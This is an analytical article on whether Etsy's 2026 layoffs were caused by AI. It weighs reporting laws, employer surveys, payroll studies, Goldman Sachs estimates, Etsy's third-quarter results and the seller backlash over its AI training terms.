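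Neither law was in force when Etsy announced its layoffs. Both also depend on WARN notices, so they do not cover smaller layoffs or jobs that a company stops filling. If Etsy used AI to avoid replacing 50 engineers who resigned over a year, it would not have to send a WARN notice.

New York's proposed AI Labor Information Act would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Both houses of the state legislature approved it in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsors called on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She had not acted by 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI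 workforce legislation* (2026). Etsy has about 1,600 employees left, far above the bill's threshold.

A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would also have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, said the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

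These measures all let the employer decide whether AI was responsible. In the earlier example of a checkout team that needs ten engineers instead of twelve, one company would report two AI-related cuts and another would report none, and both could defend their answer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by asking employers to list the tasks that departing staff had done and state whether software now does them, instead of asking whether AI caused the cuts. It would then be easier to prove an answer false, and companies would have less room to choose a convenient definition of "caused".

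### Surveys of employers

Managers answering a confidential survey don't need to impress investors or reassure staff. In August 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in its region about AI. About 1% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, and 13% expected to do so in the next six. Most of the strongest coding agents came out after the survey, so the share that has laid off workers because of AI is probably higher in 2026.

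Managers were much more likely to imagine future AI layoffs than to report past ones, which is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. This fits one of the four meanings of "driven by AI", in which a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do more later. It is unclear whether a manager who makes such a cut should tell a survey that AI was the reason.

Surveys of this kind usually count firms rather than jobs, so a restaurant group with 40 staff can count as much as a bank with 40,000. The person who fills in the form may not know why the company cut a particular number of jobs. Since the answers are confidential, an outsider can't look up Etsy's.

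The earlier calculation of how far to trust a denial assumed that AI was the main cause at 40 of every 100 companies that lay people off. A good survey could still replace that assumption with an estimate. The New York Fed's 1% can't be used for this, because it is a share of all service firms, most of which may not have laid anyone off. If 10% of them had, for example, AI would have played a part at one in ten of the firms with layoffs.

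### Comparing jobs that AI can and can't do

Economists can use payroll records instead of asking employers. They score each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could do. Software developers and customer service agents score high, while nurses and roofers score low. Then they track employment in each occupation, starting before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI is reducing employment, the high-scoring occupations should lose more jobs, or add fewer, than the low-scoring ones.

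Suppose a group of employers had 100 young software developers and 100 young maintenance workers in 2022, and by 2026 they have 85 developers and 105 maintenance workers. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, there would be 105 developers, so the actual number is 19% lower than expected. Of the 20 missing jobs, 15 existed in 2022 and 5 were never added. Those 15 could have disappeared without a layoff if developers left and their employers did not replace them.

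According to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, a study published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in August 2026 found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. A year earlier, the lab's researchers had estimated the relative fall at 13%, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. They also compared occupations within the same company. A company in trouble may cut all kinds of staff, and this comparison removes any effect that is equal across its occupations.

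Comparing workers within the same company doesn't rule out every other cause. Technology companies hired very heavily in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates, and both could have hurt young developers more than maintenance workers. If so, part of the 19% has nothing to do with AI. The result for young workers also can't be applied to everyone, since experienced staff may benefit from tools that do a beginner's work.

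Other labour market data show less disruption. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, said she was not seeing AI replace workers en masse (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Both are compatible with the Stanford finding, because young people in exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that a large fall in their employment would barely change the national unemployment rate.

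Given this research, it would help to know the seniority of the 220 people Etsy laid off, as well as their roles. The layoffs would resemble the pattern in the payroll data if most of them were junior engineers who wrote routine code, but not if most had years of experience.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Goldman Sachs strategist Sarah Dong wrote in early December 2026 that employers had attributed about 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, including some 1,200 in October (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). She found the weakness in employment concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for the industry as a whole.

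Goldman's figure of 208,000 may not be independent confirmation of the Challenger count. Faisal notes that the bank has not shown how it counts these layoffs. Its October figure nearly matches the one implied by the Challenger data, and its 208,000 total is fairly close to the roughly 193,000 AI cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded from 2023 to the end of October. Goldman may therefore be relying on the same announcements, perhaps with some additions. If so, its total has the same gap and probably omits Etsy's 220 jobs too.

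Dong's evidence on unemployment and hiring is more useful because it doesn't depend on what companies say. In August, Goldman's researchers described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to a memo from the bank.

The bank also compared the 208,000 cuts with 319,000 new data-centre construction jobs, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That comparison is about whether AI is adding or removing jobs overall, and it can't show why any one company laid people off. An engineer laid off in Brooklyn is also unlikely to take a construction job in Texas.

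Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, estimated in October that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). This helps explain why the bank said a month later that the wave of AI layoffs was delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

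If Briggs is right, counts of the reasons companies give for layoffs will be least reliable in a recession. A company might install software that does the work of 50 people, keep them on while business is good, and lay them off when sales fall. It could then truthfully give the economy as its reason. Etsy cut jobs while its sales were growing, whereas this pattern would predict automation layoffs when sales fall. But that only slightly supports Etsy's denial, since the pattern comes from older technologies and several companies credited AI for cuts they made while growing.

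### Records that would settle a single case

The best evidence about Etsy would come from tracking what happens to the work that the 220 people used to do. For example, an engineer might have spent 20 hours a week writing tests for new code, 10 hours investigating failures and 10 hours in meetings to coordinate releases. A year after she leaves, an AI agent might be writing the tests and a colleague investigating the failures, while the meetings might have stopped because two departments merged. In that case, AI would be doing half of her old work and a colleague a quarter, and the reorganisation would have eliminated the rest.

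An investigator who did this for all 220 jobs could estimate how much of the work had gone to AI. She would still have to ask whether Etsy would have kept the jobs without AI. For example, the colleague may have time to investigate failures only because AI has sped up the rest of his work, in which case AI's share is larger than half. Merging the departments might have saved the 10 hours of meetings even without AI.

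The same test works on companies that attribute their layoffs to AI. Human Resources Director observes that a plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify what work the company will redesign or what skills it will build. An employer whose software has taken over jobs should be able to list the tasks, say when the change happened and give some measure of the results.

Outsiders can't see task lists, but they can see some of a company's later hiring. Job advertisements give titles, skills and locations, and former employees often update their online profiles. Different explanations for the layoffs predict different records:

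| Explanation | Work a year later | Hiring | Planning papers from before the layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaced staff | AI tools do most of it | Few openings for the same jobs | Job cuts calculated from expected AI gains |
| AI changed the skills needed | Staff with other skills do different work | Many openings for machine learning specialists | A list of skills to lose and gain |
| Etsy removed silos and handoffs | Teams no longer need much of it | Engineers and designers, but few managers | A new structure with fewer layers |
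| Etsy wanted lower costs | Remaining staff do it, or nobody does | Few openings, or the same jobs in cheaper countries | A savings target set before the new structure |

Job advertisements are easier to observe than the other records but easier to misread. A company may advertise few jobs because AI has made its staff more productive or because its sales have slowed. But if Etsy soon advertised for the same kinds of engineers it had laid off, on similar pay, it would be hard to argue that AI had made them unnecessary.

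Some of the laid-off employees may already have the breakdown by role that Etsy did not publish. US employers often pay severance only to staff who sign away their right to sue. In a group layoff, federal age discrimination law requires employers that do this to give anyone aged 40 or over a written list. It must show the job titles and ages of the people chosen to leave, and the ages of people in the same jobs who are staying. If Etsy set this condition, a former employee could use the list to check whether the cuts fell mainly on managers or on engineers. The list might cover only that employee's part of the company, though, and would not give reasons for the cuts.

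Etsy's internal planning documents would be the strongest evidence, and the order in which they were written would matter as much as their content. Patel Goyal said the company had not started with a cost target or a goal of becoming smaller. If so, the early documents should deal with teams and reporting lines, and the number of job cuts should appear later. Her account would be contradicted by, for example, a spreadsheet from the spring in which Etsy calculated a smaller workforce by assuming that AI would raise each engineer's output by 15%.

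Such papers rarely become public unless someone leaks them or a court orders a company to hand them over. Unions can sometimes get some of this information. The nurses' union at Montefiore filed a grievance that, under the nurses' new contract, would require the hospital to meet union leaders if AI was involved. Most American software engineers have no union. Even a leaked plan would need careful reading, because managers sometimes promise savings from AI to get a budget approved and then cut jobs for other reasons.

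## Has the reorganisation done what Etsy said it would?

By early December 2026, four months after Etsy announced the layoffs, its sales were growing faster than before them. But the growth had begun well before August, and it was too early to judge most of Etsy's promises about speed, investment and hiring. Some longtime sellers had already closed their shops over a new clause on AI training, which cast doubt on Etsy's claim to be a "human-centered marketplace".

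### The August promises

Outsiders can check Etsy's four main promises from August only in part.

| Promise | What would confirm it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions and execution | Less time between proposing a change and releasing it | Unproven |
| Continued investment | Spending on product, marketing and trust that outpaces sales | Too early to tell |
| Hiring in priority areas | More specialists, and in time a workforce above 1,600 | Hard to test, since Etsy set no number or date |
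| People combined with technology | AI that helps staff and sellers without taking their work | Disputed by some sellers |

Etsy could measure its speed by counting the days from proposal to release for every app change before and after the layoffs, but outsiders see only the launches. In August, Etsy was still testing its gifting assistant, and by late October it was using an AI shopping assistant for complex searches, according to Wahba. This is consistent with teams working faster, but Etsy had started work on such assistants under the old structure, and nobody outside the company knows how long they would have taken without the reorganisation.

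### Third-quarter results

Etsy's revenue for July to September rose 11% to $692.5 million, and GMS rose 9% to $2.65 billion. Etsy had forecast GMS growth of 4% to 6%, or $2.53 billion to $2.58 billion based on the marketplace GMS of $2,432.6 million it reported a year earlier. The result was about $70 million above the top of that range. Revenue grew faster than GMS because the take rate rose from about 25.7% to 26.1%.

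Active buyers also increased from a year earlier, for the first time in two years. Shares jumped 6.7% immediately after the results, according to FinancialContent's *Etsy (NYSE:ETSY) reports strong Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). But analysts expected revenue to grow only 3.9% over the next twelve months, so they did not think this pace would last.

These figures can't be credited to the layoffs. Etsy announced the plan five weeks into the thirteen-week quarter and spent the other eight weeks carrying it out. Teams that are losing colleagues and taking over their work usually slow down before they speed up. GMS had also been growing since the last quarter of 2025, when spending by US buyers rose for the first time in four years, according to MarketBeat's *Etsy Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Etsy had already beaten its own forecast before the layoffs, exceeding the top of its second-quarter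 range by about $50 million.

The reorganisation explains even less of the rise in active buyers. The September count includes everyone who had bought something since the previous October, and about ten of those twelve months came before the layoffs. The decline in buyers had also been slowing, from 5.0% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, so a small rise continued that trend.

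Etsy had warned that the changes might disrupt its business, and its sales show no sign that they did. This is only mildly reassuring, because a marketplace can run for months on software its former engineers wrote. Any harm from losing them would probably appear later, as slower improvements or more faults.

### Costs, savings and hiring

In August, Etsy expected the layoffs to cost about $35 million, mostly in the third quarter. Two profit measures for that quarter allow a rough check. Adjusted EBITDA, which excludes restructuring costs, was $210.4 million. Operating profit, which includes them, was 16.1% of revenue, or about $111 million. The $99 million difference also includes depreciation and share-based pay. If share-based pay was still about $53 million, as in the first quarter, the other $46 million covers restructuring, depreciation and everything else. The restructuring charge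 was therefore probably well under $46 million, which is consistent with Etsy's estimate.

Adjusted EBITDA margin rose to 30.4%, from 29.2% in the second quarter. If all 220 people had left the payroll by mid-August, Etsy would have saved about $7 million by the end of September, or about 1% of revenue, based on the earlier estimate of $55 million a year. Many probably left later, so the actual saving is likely to be smaller.

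Higher sales better explain why profit beat expectations. Revenue was $25.2 million above the analysts' consensus. Etsy keeps about 72% of revenue after direct costs, so the extra sales were worth about $18 million after those costs. That is more than the $14.5 million by which adjusted EBITDA beat the consensus.

The higher margin doesn't show that Etsy has broken its promise to reinvest, either, since hiring takes longer than laying people off. Etsy's annual report for 2026, due early in 2027, should show more clearly how its workforce has changed and what it spent on product development.

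Even Etsy's headcount may not show the change in skills that Patel Goyal described. If 10% of its 1,600 remaining employees leave in a normal year, Etsy loses about 40 people each quarter. It could replace them with 40 machine learning engineers and still report 1,600 employees.

### The rule on photographs

On 22 October, Etsy announced that most listings for physical products must include at least one unedited photograph of the actual item. Sellers must also disclose when they have used AI to create an item. *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules* (Okeke, 2026) adds that Etsy banned AI-generated patterns, recipes and other practical guides, but still allows some AI-assisted work if the seller plays a meaningful creative part.

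The rule should make it harder to sell something that does not exist or looks nothing like its picture. It does less to stop resellers of mass-produced goods, who can easily photograph a factory-made mug. Image generators can also produce a convincing snapshot of a mug, so Etsy has to judge whether the photograph is real.

Etsy uses AI to help find listings that break its rules, and would struggle without it. The site has more than 100 million items for sale. If a person spent one minute on each, checking them all once would take about 830 employees working full-time for a year, more than half of Etsy's remaining workforce. But software that wrongly flagged 1% of honest listings would flag about a million of them. *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Andrei Hagiu, who studies platforms at Boston University, as saying that "enforcement will inevitably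 be imperfect". Combining people with technology makes sense for this task, with software narrowing down the listings and people deciding the doubtful cases.

### The dispute over AI training

Four days after announcing the photograph rule, Etsy published new terms of use, due to take effect on 16 December. Under these terms, Etsy and its partners could use members' content to "develop, train, test and improve" AI. For an illustrator, that includes pictures of everything in the shop. On 28 October, Patel Goyal told analysts that human creativity would matter even more as AI made products easier to copy, which she called a paradox, according to PYMNTS's *Etsy Aims to Balance Human Creations With AI Innovations* (2026).

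The dispute that followed is relevant to Etsy's attitude to AI and to its sellers, but it is not evidence of why 220 employees lost their jobs.

*Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content* (Morton, 2026) raised doubts on 29 October about whether sellers could opt out. By mid-November, artists were posting farewell messages on social media, *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (Foley, 2026) reported. Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting card artist, deleted a shop with 11,200 sales and more than 3,000 reviews. Cognitive Surplus, which sells science-inspired stationery, closed its shop after 13 years and 67,000 sales. Leaving hurt sellers because they couldn't take their reviews to another site and Christmas was weeks away. *Artists Leave Etsy In Droves Over New AI Training Terms* (Lang, 2026) described the same loss for independent animators who sell prints and stickers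 between jobs.

#### Etsy's defence

James Ossman, Etsy's vice president of customer operations, responded on 16 November that sellers still owned their work, that Etsy did not train AI to copy it, and that the terms did not change what the company was already doing. Etsy used AI to detect fraud, improve search and build tools for sellers.

Etsy's engineering blog supports part of this. In May, Geitner described a model that writes hidden summaries of listings to help shoppers find them. The model was trained on sellers' own listings. A search engine that could not learn from listings would serve sellers badly. But if Etsy was already training AI on this material, its terms had not plainly told sellers so. Okeke found no such provision in the previous version.

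Patel Goyal also argued that Etsy's "success is tied to yours", because buyers come for what sellers make. That is true of sellers as a group, but less true of any one seller. If someone sells copies of Millard's cards on Etsy, Millard loses the sale but Etsy still collects its fees.

#### The sellers' objection

Sellers objected mainly to how much permission they were giving. Millard wrote that his work was "not free fuel for an AI slop business model". The licence is perpetual and irrevocable, and Etsy can extend it to other companies. Closing a shop doesn't clearly withdraw permission to use what the seller has already uploaded, and a company can't easily remove one artist's pictures from a model trained on them.

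The terms also forbid anyone else to train AI on material from the marketplace without Etsy's permission, even if they copy it by hand, but give sellers no comparable right to refuse Etsy. One seller who planned to stay, and who described themselves on Reddit as a Native artist, asked only for a way to opt out, because much of their work drew on months of research into tribal designs and had never been widely posted online.

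Elizabeth Pich and Jonathan Kunz, who draw the webcomic *War and Peas*, also closed their shop. They called the timing "insidious" because it limited sellers' freedom to decide.

#### The revision of 23 November

By 20 November, Etsy had said it would change the policy after hearing complaints (The Straits Times, *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy*, 2026). Patel Goyal announced the new wording three days later and admitted that Etsy "should've given you more context". Morton's *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* (2026) compared the new wording with the October version.

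| Subject | 26 October | 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI training by Etsy, its partners and vendors | Allowed | Still allowed, to help provide and improve Etsy's services |
| Models that copy sellers' items | No promise | Etsy promises not to train models designed for this |
| Partners' and vendors' own models | No promise | Etsy says it does not intend to help them imitate items |
| Opting out | A reference to any opt-out rights that applied | Reference removed |
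| Licence | Perpetual and irrevocable | Unchanged |

Some coverage made the concession sound larger than it was. Moon's (2026) headline, *Etsy says it will not use sellers' content to train AI*, suggested a complete ban, but the article explained that Etsy had ruled out only AI that could copy sellers' work. Even that explanation is a little generous, because the promise covers only models "designed" to replace sellers' creativity or copy their items, not every model that could do so.

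A partner might train an image model on thousands of greeting cards to help sellers make better product pictures. The model may also learn which jokes, colours and layouts are common on cards. If a user later asks it for a funny cactus card, it could produce something close to an existing one, even though nobody designed it for copying. The artist who made the original would then face new competition even though Etsy had kept its promise.

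The promise is weaker still where it concerns Etsy's partners. It begins with "We", and the next sentence describes Etsy's "purpose" in working with other companies without expressly restricting what they may do. Morton's narrower reading therefore fits the text better than Okeke's, which is that neither Etsy nor its partners will train copycat models. Etsy may have restricted its partners by contract, but it doesn't tell sellers so in the terms.

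The revision was still a real concession, because it put Ossman's assurance into the agreement itself, and it came quickly once Etsy had decided to act. But Etsy took three weeks to give its first explanation, even though SoundCloud had angered musicians with an AI training clause the year before. That is a poor result for a company that had just reorganised to coordinate better, although most of the cuts fell on product teams, and terms of use are mainly the work of lawyers and the staff who deal with sellers.

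#### How much the departures matter

Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter, 6.5% more than a year earlier, so even 10,000 departures would be less than 0.2% of them. Established shops make up a larger share of sales than of sellers. Cognitive Surplus averaged about 5,150 sales a year, or about $129,000 of GMS at an assumed $25 per sale. A thousand shops of that size would account for a little over 1% of Etsy's yearly GMS. If they left, Etsy would lose less than that, because many of their customers would buy something else on the site.

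The damage to Etsy's reputation is harder to estimate. EcomCrew's *Etsy Calls Itself “Human-Centered”* had already questioned in August whether the company's treatment of sellers matched its slogan, and artists who publicly leave Etsy give buyers a reason to do the same. Etsy published the disputed terms almost four weeks after the third quarter ended, so any effect on sales will first appear in its results for the fourth quarter of 2026.
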